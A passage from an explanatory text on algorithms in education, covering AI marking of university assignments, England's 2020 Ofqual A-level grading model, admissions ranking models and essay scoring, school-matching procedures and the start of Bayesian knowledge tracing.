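Agreement with human markers in one setting is weak evidence of agreement in another. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (October 2026) used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 27 versions of the instructions, to mark psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. They chose the best version for each model using a fifth of the 761 assignments, then tested it on the rest. The highest quadratic weighted kappa, from any model or combination of models, was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan.

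No model or set of instructions was best everywhere. Giving the models a university's full marking criteria helped none of them, and made Gemini less accurate. Differences in the mix of strong and weak work accounted for only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest may reflect differences in the assignments, the students' writing or the markers.

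All three models bunched their marks. When the human marks for two assignments differed by ten points, the models' marks differed on average by about three points or less. Together, the models marked work 11.6 points too high when humans had given it less than 50, and marked first-class work 11.9 points too low. Averaging their marks did not solve this, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. A university that uses a second model to check the first may therefore become more confident in the marks without making them more accurate.

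Measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 38.5 per cent of the variation in the models' combined marks but 11.1 per cent in the human marks. Some of this difference is a statistical effect of averaging several models, but it was also present for each model separately. More complex sentences raised the models' marks but had no detectable effect on the human marks.

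These models are older than the best ones that Rangel and Davalos tested. Each assignment also had only one agreed human mark, so the study could not measure how consistent the human markers were. Corsi and colleagues found that the models gave lower marks than humans on average, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a paper that found the reverse. How harshly AI marks seems to depend on the model and the assignment.

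### What makes an essay good

Better measurement could fix many of these problems without anyone having to settle what good writing is. A school can estimate how harshly a model marks, check this again after each update, and test whether padding an essay raises its mark. It can also have several people mark the same essays to reduce the effect of one person's mistake.

Some differences between markers are value disagreements. Suppose one teacher gives a lively, badly spelled essay a 5 because it conveys the pupil's voice, and another gives it a 3 because readers should not have to work out misspelled words. Researchers often average the two and treat the 4 as the true mark, so a program trained to predict it reproduces a compromise that neither teacher chose. The usual statistics also count the teachers' difference as error, even though both may have marked as they intended.

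Correctness can partly be measured, since people mostly agree on whether a word is misspelled or a date is wrong, though they may disagree about how many marks to deduct for ten misspellings. Originality is harder to define. An argument that is new to a 13-year-old may be familiar to her teacher, and a department has to decide whether she gets credit for thinking of it herself. Even with an agreed definition, markers would still have to decide whether an original essay with a weak structure is better than a conventional, well-organised one.

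Effort and progress raise a different problem, because a single essay may show neither. A pupil who has gone from a 2 to a 3 since September, while learning English, may have achieved more than a classmate who gets a 5 every time. Earlier essays and drafts would help to measure each pupil's progress. But some teachers think a mark should describe only the work, because a university or employer needs to know what the pupil can do, while others use marks to encourage pupils. A school could give separate marks for attainment and progress, though it would still have to decide which one counts towards a prize or a place in the top set.

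Written marking criteria do not remove these disagreements. Corsi and colleagues cite research showing that even experienced markers in the same department interpret the criteria differently. Talking to markers can reveal what they reward. The data scientist whose model did not give the top mark also printed essays, gave them to colleagues who had been teachers, and asked them why a marker had given each essay its score.

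### The case for consistency

A pupil's mark should not depend on who marks the essay or whether it is first or fiftieth in the pile, but human marks often do. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of a British psychology degree in which the correlation between first and second markers on compulsory units ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Their three models each marked the same 165 assignments five times, and each gave between 87 and 99 per cent of them the same degree class every time.

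A program may also be better than a person at ignoring spelling mistakes. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which these mistakes greatly affected human scores, whereas their own system largely disregarded them. That is an advantage in a test of teamwork, particularly for a dyslexic student. Programs are also cheap, so pupils could get comments on several drafts when a teacher has time to read only one. Rangel and Davalos put the cost of marking 150 essays at between 2 cents and $1.08.

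A program can mark consistently and still be wrong. Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company provides AI-assisted assessment, give the example of a ten-word spelling test in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026). Different markers would agree on the score, but it would be a poor measure of how well a child writes. Similarly, Sunkavalli found that having a model mark an essay several times and averaging the results made the marks steadier but not as accurate as human marks. People can also be consistent, since trained markers differed much less in harshness than the models did on the American essays in that audit.

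The argument for automated marking is strongest where a school can find a consistent error and correct it. A harsh teacher may affect thirty pupils without anyone noticing. A program that marks too harshly affects everyone who uses it, but the school can detect the pattern by comparing the program's marks with teachers' marks on a hundred essays. A small remaining error does little harm in comments on a draft but matters much more for a degree class, and the models that Corsi and colleagues tested were least accurate for the strongest and weakest students. Teachers could mark the extreme cases themselves and use the program for the rest. They would still need to agree on how much spelling and originality should count before marking the hundred essays, because the program's marks will be adjusted to match theirs.

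## England's 2020 exam grades and the national grade distribution

In summer 2020, England's exam boards had to award grades with no exam papers to mark, because the government had cancelled exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. The grades with the most immediate consequences were for A levels, the subject exams that students usually take at 18. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and university offers usually depend on them.

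In *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, the education secretary (Williamson, 2020) told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to base results on schools' judgements of their students and to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". These instructions would conflict if the schools' judgements produced a different distribution.

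For each student in each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade she would most likely have got, officially called a centre assessment grade (CAG), and her rank among classmates with the same grade. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. In earlier studies, about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings and used a statistical model to decide how many of each grade a school would get.

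### How the model worked

For each school, subject and grade, the model calculated P, the share of students who would get that grade or a higher one:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p), which simplifies to P = C + r(q − p)

- C is the share of the school's students who got that grade or higher in earlier years, usually 2017 to 2019.
- p is the share one would have expected among those earlier students, given their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and the national link between GCSE and A-level grades.
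- q is the same expectation for the 2020 students.
- r is the share of students whose GCSE results the boards could find, either in 2020 or in the earlier years, whichever was lower.

The difference q − p shows how much stronger or weaker the 2020 students looked than earlier ones. If the boards could find few GCSE results, r was small and the prediction stayed close to the school's past results.

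Suppose 20 per cent of a school's earlier maths students got an A*, so C is 20. The share of A*s predicted from their GCSEs was 25 per cent (p), the share predicted from the 2020 students' GCSEs is 30 per cent (q), and r is 0.8. Then P = 20 + 0.8 × (30 − 25) = 24 per cent. In a class of 25, that makes six A*s, which go to the six students the teachers ranked highest. If the teachers thought nine students deserved an A*, three of them get a lower grade.

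The class could have expected seven or eight A*s at the national rate for students with GCSE results like theirs. It gets fewer mainly because the school's earlier students did worse than their own GCSE results suggested, and the model assumes the new students will too.

Converting percentages into whole students could be harsh on those ranked lowest in a class. The model placed the student ranked 25th out of 25 at (25 − 0.5) ÷ 25, or 98 per cent of the way down. If the predicted pass rate was below 98 per cent, she got a U, whatever her teachers thought. Steven Proud of the University of Bristol, writing for the Economics Observatory, gives an example in which two students in a class of 20 have to fail because some students in earlier years failed. The boards finally adjusted grades to bring national results in each subject closer to a prediction, which could move students near a grade boundary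 up or down.

In a privacy statement, Ofqual (2020) said that the model used no artificial intelligence. European data protection law gives people some protection from solely automated decisions, and Ofqual argued that the grades were not solely automated because teachers ranked the students and exam-board staff checked the results. But the teachers did not control how many of each grade their school would get, and the staff checked subjects and schools rather than each student's work. The case is relevant to more advanced software because a formula turned a disputed view of fairness into grades for a whole country at once, and a machine-learning model with the same aim would have raised the same dispute.

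### Small classes and independent schools

A school's past results are a poor guide when it enters only a few students. Ofqual therefore measured class size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry in earlier years, an average that is closer to the smaller number. When this average was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone determined how many of each grade the school received. Between 5 and 15, the exam boards combined the teachers' grades with the model's results.

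For example, a school with 6 German students in 2020 and 12 over the previous three years has a harmonic mean of 2 ÷ (1/6 + 1/12) = 8. That is seven-tenths of the way down from 15 to 5, so the teachers' grades get 70 per cent of the weight.

Teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's, which gave students in small classes an advantage. Ofqual could have kept the national totals fixed by lowering the grades of students in larger classes, but it decided this would be unfair to those students and let the totals rise. In German, teachers' grades alone determined results at about 70 per cent of schools, and the share of entries awarded an A or A* rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019. The share rose by 0.8 points in maths, where teachers' grades alone determined results at 9 per cent of schools.

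Fee-charging independent schools tend to be small. Proud reports that in 2019 they entered an average of 64 students for A levels, compared with 91 at non-selective academies, which are state schools, and 685 at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual's figures for the share of grades at A or above show how the main types of school fared under the model:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in percentage points |
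|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective secondary | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Independent schools gained most in percentage points, but they and comprehensives both gained about a tenth relative to their 2019 results, while colleges gained almost nothing. Class size is the most likely explanation for much of these differences, although the students also changed between the two years.

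### Whose grades fell

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the A-level grades teachers submitted, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Most reductions were by one grade, which can be enough for a student to lose a university place, but about 1,400 results fell by three or more grades.

Whether poorer students lost more than richer ones depends on the grade threshold. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) divides students into three groups by a measure of deprivation. Among the poorest third, teachers proposed that 85.0 per cent of grades be C or above, and the model cut this share to 74.6 per cent. Among the richest third, the share fell less, from 89.3 to 81.0 per cent. The share of grades at A or above fell slightly more among the richest third.

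But the poorest third still did better than in 2019, when 72.6 per cent of their grades were at C or above. The gap between the richest and poorest thirds at that level was 7.7 percentage points in 2019. It would have been 4.3 points with teachers' grades and was 6.4 with the model's. Ofqual warns that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students' grades more than other students', so the gap in teachers' grades may have been misleadingly small.

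Ofqual's policy was that the model should neither widen nor narrow existing gaps. This treats the results of earlier years as the right baseline, which is not a neutral choice. Ofqual itself thought those results probably reflected unequal opportunities.

### Fairness between years, schools and students

People had good reasons to want three different things from the grades. Universities, employers, and students in other years who would compete for the same places wanted an A in 2020 to mean the same as an A in 2019. Students also wanted all schools to apply the same standard, so that nobody gained from having a generous teacher. And each student had a claim of *individual desert* to be judged on her own work.

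Ofqual designed the model to make grades comparable between years and between schools. A student's own work affected her grade only through her rank, and her GCSE results counted only as part of her class's results. Cuthbert (2020), an emeritus professor of higher education management, objected in *A-Levels 2020* that the model judged students "on the merits of previous cohorts from the same school" and that it made classmates compete for a limited number of grades for the first time.

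Students compete for grades to some extent every year, because exam boards use national statistics to help decide how many marks each grade requires. But in a normal year, a brilliant student at a school with poor results can get an A* by writing an outstanding paper. Under the 2020 model, she might miss one because of the grades of students who left before she started the course.

Holding schools to a common standard therefore did not ensure that equally good students got the same grades. The student ranked seventh in the maths class might have got an A* at a school with better past results. Students at improving schools had a similar complaint, because Ofqual chose not to account for trends. It pointed out that only 0.8 per cent of schools improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. This is a good reason to distrust trends in general, but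 it does not help students whose schools really had improved.

If the model could have predicted every student's exam result perfectly, most of this conflict would have disappeared, because ordinary exams broadly serve all three aims. It could not, so Ofqual had to decide which errors to accept. Ofqual acknowledged that giving many students too low a grade would harm their prospects far more than giving them too high a grade. It still aimed to keep results broadly in line with earlier years, to protect the credibility of grades, students in other years and a university system that relies on stable results. Better statistics could only have made this choice between values less painful.

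Ofqual was more open about its aims than a school that buys a ranking. In its consultation, 89 per cent of respondents supported its aims and 54 per cent agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades. But according to Cuthbert, Ofqual refused a parliamentary committee's request to publish the model, because schools could have used the details to work out their grades in advance. People could therefore support "maintaining standards" without seeing what this would mean for a student with a given rank.

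### The case for adjusting teachers' grades

Ofqual had strong evidence that teachers' grades were too generous overall. Using them unchanged would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1 to 64.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would perform on a "good day".

Giving students the grades they would get on a good day can inflate results even if every teacher is honest. Suppose ten students each have an even chance of an A or a B. A teacher can defend giving any one of them an A, but if she gives all ten an A, she awards about twice as many as an exam would have. Ofqual's model might correctly allow only five As, but it would have to give them to the five highest-ranked students, even if the fifth and sixth were almost equal. Evidence that teachers assumed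 a good day therefore supports reducing the total number of high grades more than it supports lowering any particular student's grade.

Some schools also graded more optimistically than others, so without an adjustment, students with cautious teachers would have been at a disadvantage. Exam boards already moderate teachers' coursework marks for the same reason, but in 2020 they had no common piece of work to compare.

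Ofqual also defended the model's accuracy. In tests on 2019 data, the model predicted more than 90 per cent of students' results to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. The tests excluded schools with fewer than ten students in a subject and assumed that teachers would rank students correctly. In *Fairness in awarding* (2020), a blog post published a week before the results, Ofqual accepted that no statistical model could determine how a particular student would have done in the exam.

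That limitation is a reason to allow individual appeals, but the rules gave students no right to challenge their school's judgement. Ofqual argued that nobody was better placed than teachers to judge a student's likely grade. This is a reasonable answer to a student who thinks her teachers ranked her too low, but a poor one to a student who wants the grade her teachers chose, and Cuthbert had proposed appeals for that purpose. Schools could appeal if their past results were an unsuitable guide, for example because a single-sex school had become co-educational. More successful appeals would also have raised national results, which the minister had told Ofqual to avoid as far as possible.

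### The switch to teachers' grades

Students received the model's A-level grades on 13 August. In a second direction that day, Williamson repeated that his priority was for students to receive grades that "reflected the work they had put in", an aim the fixed distribution had made harder to achieve. The government abandoned the model after several days of hostile headlines. A note on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to 17 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students then got the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's.

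This reversed the model's reductions but made grades less comparable. Ofqual's *Grading GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2021* (2020) reports that the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 38.1 per cent in 2020. The increase was 16.9 percentage points in further maths, 18.5 in computing and 22.3 in music. Ofqual found it hard to explain these differences by what students had learned. At GCSE, the share of 16-year-olds who got at least a grade 4 rose by 9.7 percentage points in English language and 5.6 in maths, yet a national test had found a very slight improvement in maths and none in English.

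Teachers' grades did not guarantee that each student got the grade she deserved either. A student with a strict teacher could still get a lower grade than an equally good student elsewhere. She could take an exam in the autumn, but Cuthbert expected this would usually mean waiting a year to start university. Some students' grades went back up too late, because popular courses had already filled.

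In December 2020, Ofqual planned to keep grades at about that year's higher level in the exams it expected to hold in 2021, while spreading the extra generosity evenly across subjects. Students would get, on average, about two-thirds of a grade more than they would have in 2019. Stacey (2020), in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, told the minister that the regulator would put its duty to promote public confidence above its duty to secure standards, which she called "an unprecedented step". Ofqual had argued in August that generous grades would undermine confidence in the results, but by December it had concluded that the public was more likely to trust them than a return to 2019 standards.

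## University admissions and school places

The formula that set England's 2020 grades also affected many university places, which were tied to exam grades. Nearly all selective American universities instead use some form of *holistic review*, in which staff consider grades, essays, activities and an applicant's circumstances together. Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, notes that universities differ in how much weight they give each element. Staff can use holistic review for years without agreeing on what merit is, but a developer building a model to help them has to choose a target variable.

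### Three targets and three ideas of merit

| Target variable | What counts as merit | Who might lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Past admission decisions | Resembling the people staff chose before | An applicant with strengths that earlier staff overlooked |
| Later grades | Doing well in university courses | An applicant who would choose the hardest courses |
| Graduation | Finishing the degree | An applicant who might have to leave for lack of money |

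Admissions models are commonly trained to predict past decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, defend this target, arguing that a university assembles a class to meet several goals and that later grades reflect only some of them. A model trained on past decisions learns to weigh all these goals as earlier staff did, but it can also learn their prejudices. The University of Texas at Austin used such a model, called GRADE, to help sort graduate applications. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, report that the university dropped it in 2020 amid widespread concern that it reinforced historical biases.

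A model trained to predict later grades, such as the average above 3.0 that one developer proposed, does not directly copy past decisions by admissions staff. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) simulated admissions for a nationally representative sample of American teenagers, ranking them by predicted college grades. The researchers measured the shares of each simulated class who had a grade average below 2.75 and who were Black. A model that knew applicants' race achieved a better combination of the two than one that did not. High-school results and test scores relate to college grades differently for Black and white students, so the race-blind model misranked some Black applicants. Leaving out race therefore widened a measurement gap. Whether a university should use race to narrow it is a question of values and law.

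None of the three targets measures how much an applicant would gain from a place, a limitation they share with scores that rank pupils by risk.

### Two plausible scores for one applicant

Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran an experiment at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring admission tests during the pandemic, so staff had lost a familiar way to decide which applications to read first. Instead, a model estimated each applicant's chance of admission, which staff saw as a score from 1 to 10, with 10 for the tenth of applicants most likely to get in. The university did not automatically admit or reject anyone based on the score.

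The researchers used the same method to build two models, one from a single year's applications and the other from two years'. They were almost equally accurate, with AU-ROCs of 0.869 and 0.878 in one test, but they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. Where the scores differed, they were about two points apart on average. Staff saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it.

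Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, about 4.4 per cent got in when staff saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so chance could easily have produced it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues conclude that decisions hardly depended on which model's score staff saw, and that their data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point.

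With so few places, though, an effect of one percentage point would be large, since it would raise a 4 per cent chance of admission to 5 per cent, an increase of a quarter. Other results make an undetected effect of that size less likely. Wider gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects, and the estimated effect was slightly negative among applicants who scored 9 or 10 from at least one model.

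The experiment tested whether arbitrary differences between models affected applicants, not whether the target was a good one. Both models learned from the same office's decisions. If earlier staff had undervalued applicants from rural schools, for example, both scores would probably have undervalued them too. Every applicant had a score, so the results can't show how staff would have decided without one. Staff may have given the scores little weight, or relied on them but ignored modest differences. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

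### Ranking applicants without race

In June 2023, the US Supreme Court effectively banned race-conscious admissions. Lee, Harvey and colleagues used 59,833 applications to one university to estimate how the ban would change the university's model for ranking applicants. They trained one version on all the usable data and another without race and ethnicity, then compared the top fifth of applicants ranked by each version.

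| | With race data | Without race data |
|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities in the top fifth | 53% | 20% |
| Average admission-test percentile in the top fifth | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Share of the top fifth whom the university admitted or put on its waiting list | 47% | 49% |
| Applicants consistently in the top fifth | 9% | 5% |
| Applicants who moved in and out of the top fifth | 31% | 42% |

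"Underrepresented minorities" here means Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, who made up 16 per cent of the pool. The last two rows come from retraining each version 1,000 times on random samples of the same records. The researchers counted an applicant's position as consistent if it was the same in at least 97.5 per cent of the models. Even with race data, only 9 per cent of applicants were consistently in the top fifth, so more than half of any top fifth were people a slightly different sample might have left out.

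The study concludes that removing race data made the top group less diverse without meaningfully increasing its academic merit. It uses two proxies for merit, test scores and the share of the group that the university admitted or put on its waiting list. Both rose slightly without race data, with test scores rising by the equivalent of about ten SAT points. But an average score at the 97th percentile has little room to rise, and neither proxy shows how well applicants would have done in their courses. Staff also made the admission and waiting-list decisions before the ruling, when they could consider race.

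The target mixed two aims, because American universities of this kind had sought both academic strength and a diverse class. A model trained on their decisions learns the two together, and without race data it reproduced the second less well. People will judge the fall from 53 to 20 per cent according to their values, as a loss if they think a university should select for racial diversity, or as a correction if they think race should never count.

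Lee, Harvey and colleagues argue that the order of applications in a ranking matters, even though the ranking is not an admissions list, because a class may fill up before staff reach the later applications. They base this on conversations with the admissions team and did not observe it happening.

### When an applicant's chances depend on the others

These models score each applicant separately, but staff have a limited number of places to fill. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. Few cellists apply, so the department takes them all, rejects some violinists to keep the numbers equal and fills the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department admits her and one more violinist, and rejects two bassists it would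 otherwise have taken. The results of three other applicants change, although their own applications are the same.

Dong and colleagues define a process's *instability* as the number of existing decisions that one newcomer can change. Its *variability* is the number of different people a newcomer might displace, depending on her strengths. A school that always takes the highest grades has low variability, because any successful newcomer displaces the same borderline applicant. Variability is higher at a school that fills half its places by English scores and half by maths scores.

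The researchers prove that a model with a fixed pass mark can't fully represent any process with limited places. A model that ranks everyone and takes the top names can do so only if the institution follows a single ranking. In their tests on data from New York City's high-school admissions, predictions became less accurate as applicants became less like those in the training data, and accuracy fell further for schools with more unstable and variable rules.

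New York's own tool for showing families their chances avoids this problem by simulating how the schools' known rules would apply to possible groups of applicants. A university that relies on holistic review has no written rule to simulate, and its past decisions are a less reliable guide to merit than they appear. A model trained on the music department's records would rate the two bassists as weaker applicants, even though they lost their places only because another cellist applied.

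### AI readers for application essays

In the 2025–26 admissions cycle, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two people who read each application essay with an AI model. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), a member of staff and the model each score the essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points. Previously, a third person stepped in if the two human readers' scores differed by more than four points. The university received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, and says the model will make reading faster and more consistent. People still make all final decisions, and the model is used to "confirm" the human score.

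The FAQs do not say what quality the score measures, but the questions provide some clues. Virginia Tech's *Ut Prosim Profile* asks applicants for four answers of up to 120 words each, about contributing to a community, an experience of exclusion, leadership and a personal goal. According to Fortune (2025), the model learned from past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If it learned to match past scores, its agreement with a human reader mainly confirms that the reader scores essays the way earlier readers did. If those earlier readers overrated expensive volunteering trips, a current reader who also overrates them would agree with the model, and nobody else would read the essay. Two human readers might both have overrated the trips too.

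Louis Hickman, who leads the university's research team for the project, co-wrote an earlier study that specified the qualities it assessed. In that study, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023), people recorded whether 3,131 essays about activities and work showed each of seven personal qualities. Language models trained on these judgements reproduced them successfully across demographic groups. In a national sample of 309,594 applicants, the models' scores also helped to predict who would graduate within six years. The link to graduation is stronger evidence than agreement with readers alone, but it does not settle whether a university should value a quality such as leadership for its own sake or only because leaders tend to graduate. Virginia Tech's FAQs do not say whether its model looks for the same qualities.

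The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has a narrower aim. Since 2019 it has used a commercial marking engine, Project Essay Grade, to score grammar and writing quality, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). EdScoop's *UNC uses AI to auto-score enrollment application essays* reports that scores range from one to four. The university's guidelines for readers, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, say that reading the whole essay gives "a more accurate sense of a student's writing abilities" than the score does. Fortune quotes UNC's admissions page as saying that trained human evaluators assess every application comprehensively. Because UNC states what it scores, applicants can at least dispute whether grammar should count.

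According to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges in the application*, North Carolina State University instead uses software to summarise key data from each application and transcript, and a person then reads the essay and the rest of the application. Choosing what to summarise also involves a judgement about what matters, but the software does not give the essay a score.

### Predicting graduation in Denmark

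Danish universities rank all applicants by their high-school grade average. Applicants can also ask staff to assess them for a second quota of places. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with models that predicted whether a student would complete the degree.

Ranking by grade average and degree programme gave an AU-ROC of at most 0.646. With more detailed grade information, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, reached 0.685. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, reached 0.696. Even with other information, such as family background, no model exceeded 0.705.

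Denmark had recently decided to cut university intake by 10 per cent, so the researchers asked which students each method would have turned away. Among students admitted on grades, the 10 per cent whom the models ranked lowest had a completion rate at least 9.8 percentage points lower than the 10 per cent with the lowest grade averages. Among students whom staff had assessed, the difference was at least 6.5 points. The models would therefore have rejected more students who later dropped out. Nielsen and colleagues estimate that even the simplest model would raise government revenue by $86 million a year.

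These results cover only students who were admitted, so they do not show how well the models would work for all applicants. The comparison with staff is also limited to people who chose that route. These students were older than others and had lower grades, but graduated at higher rates. Staff may have been looking for motivation or experience as well as the likelihood of finishing. If so, the study measures only part of what they were selecting for.

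Danish universities receive between $21,000 and $46,000 for each student who graduates on time, so graduation matters to their budgets as well as to students. The models' errors generally disfavored historically disadvantaged groups, although the accuracy gap between groups was similar to that of the existing methods. A minister who wanted to widen access might therefore reject the most accurate ranking, even if its predictions were correct.

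The best predictions used each applicant's list of programmes, in order of preference. Denmark deliberately leaves the list out when ranking applicants. If it affected applicants' scores, they would have a reason to change it, and the system relies on people listing what they really want.

### Matching pupils to schools

Danish admissions use a variant of *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that school districts also use to assign pupils. Each pupil lists schools in order of preference. Each school ranks pupils by priority, for instance favouring those with a sibling there or those who live nearby. Suppose Park, Hill and River schools have one place each, and three pupils apply:

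| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Hill | Park | River |
| George | Park | Hill | River |
| Hana | Park | Hill | River |

Park gives priority to Farah, then George, then Hana. Hill gives priority to Hana, then Farah, then George. River will take anyone.

1. Farah applies to Hill, while George and Hana apply to Park. Park provisionally accepts George and rejects Hana.
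2. Hana applies to Hill. She has priority over Farah there, so Hill takes her and rejects Farah.
3. Farah applies to Park, where she has priority over George. Park takes her and rejects him.
4. George applies to Hill, which keeps Hana, and then to River, which accepts him.

Farah gets Park, Hana gets Hill and George gets River. The procedure is called deferred acceptance because no acceptance is final until the applications stop.

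The result is *stable*, which means that no pupil prefers another school that has an empty place or has given one to somebody with lower priority. George would rather be at Park, but Farah has higher priority there. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) explain in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* that deferred acceptance finds the stable result that best satisfies pupils' preferences. Pupils also cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. Asking for Park did not lose Hana her place at Hill, because Hill considered her priority and not whether she had listed Hill first.

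Requiring stability can rule out swaps that pupils want. Farah and Hana would each get her first choice by swapping, and George would stay where he is. Deferred acceptance does not allow this because George has priority over Hana at Park. Another procedure, *top trading cycles*, lets pupils trade their priorities, so Farah and Hana would get their swap. It also gives families no reason to misreport their preferences, but its results may not be stable. Choosing between the two procedures involves a value judgement about whether a priority is a claim that others must respect or an advantage that pupils may exchange. Neither procedure guarantees that River is a good school or that the three schools have a mix of pupils.

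### San Francisco's stated aims

Universities that train models on past decisions leave their idea of merit unstated. San Francisco's school district stated its goals, but its assignment system did not achieve the first of them, which was to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved pupils in the same schools. From 2011, families could rank any school in the city, and the district assigned places using a variant of the top trading cycles algorithm. In December 2018, the school board found that segregation had increased and voted to replace the system.

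Robertson and colleagues group the district's goals into four values and argue that the design depended on unrealistic assumptions about families and schools. They interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

| Value | What the design assumed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, predictability and simplicity | Families would find, understand and trust an explanation | No parent they interviewed felt sure how the algorithm worked |
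| Equity and diversity | All families could make equal use of the choice | Travel, time and language limited some families' options |
| Quality schools | Parents would judge quality accurately, and competition would improve schools | Reputation and stereotypes shaped demand, and unpopular schools lacked the money to attract pupils |
| Community and continuity | Schools would have room for siblings and local children | Some schools could not fit all the children in their own area |

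The algorithm was good at satisfying preferences, which served as a value proxy for fair access. By that measure, the district's disadvantaged pupils did very well. Children from areas where schools had the lowest test scores had extra priority, and 96 per cent of them got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of other children. But at the schools they enrolled in, an average of 45.0 per cent of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2 per cent at other children's schools. The priority probably helped, since the average at their neighbourhood schools was only 31.6 per cent.

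A first choice reflects what a family can manage as well as what it wants. One parent without a car told the researchers that she could not take a kindergartner with special needs to a school three blocks uphill in the rain. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council has raised concerns about racism towards Black pupils in racially diverse classrooms, which could give a family good reason to choose another school. Because preferences differed by race and income, satisfying them tended to produce segregated schools. The 2011 algorithm did not necessarily cause the increase in segregation, since the district had used choice-based systems for almost forty years.

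The evidence that families tried to game the system is weaker. Families without the extra priority listed an average of 11.6 schools, compared with 5.5 for those with it, which Robertson and colleagues suggest may indicate strategic behaviour. But a family with less chance of getting its favourite school has an honest reason to list more alternatives. The interviews are more persuasive, because parents described receiving contradictory advice about how many schools to list. However, all 12 parents who described their background came from households with at least one university graduate, so the interviews provide little evidence about the families the district most wanted to help.

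The rules failed to reflect some of the aims, even before any family made a choice. The district ranked desegregation first among its goals, but its elementary schools gave top priority to siblings of current pupils and only then to underserved children. That second priority depended on home address, an imprecise proxy for disadvantage, and only 53 per cent of Black applicants qualified for it.

The district named both community and diversity as goals, and these would have conflicted even with better assumptions about families. In a city with segregated neighbourhoods, sending children to the nearest school helps build local communities but keeps schools segregated. The district therefore also needed to decide which goal had priority.

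Robertson and colleagues suggest publishing families' chances of getting into each school, and asking parents what they need, such as a language programme or a short journey, instead of asking only for a ranked list. They also describe another approach to equity, which would give underserved children better opportunities at schools in their own neighbourhoods. A matching algorithm can't do this because it only assigns children to existing schools.

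## Tutoring systems, mastery thresholds and chatbots

Once a child has a place at a school, software may also decide what she works on each day. A tutoring system might give her questions on adding fractions, then start her on multiplying them once it rates her as ready. The system estimates her understanding from her right and wrong answers.

### How knowledge tracing works

The classic method, *Bayesian knowledge tracing* (BKT), dates from the 1990s. It treats a skill as something a pupil either knows or does not know, and keeps an estimate, L, of the chance that she knows it. Besides a starting value for L, it needs three numbers, which developers usually work out from earlier pupils' answers:

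- S, the chance of a slip, in which a pupil who knows the skill gets a question wrong;
- G, the chance of a lucky guess, in which a pupil who does not know the skill gets a question right;
- T, the chance that a pupil who does not know the skill learns it while working on a question.

After each answer, the system first revises L in the light of what the pupil did:

- after a correct answer, L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
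- after a wrong answer, L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that she learned something from the question:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

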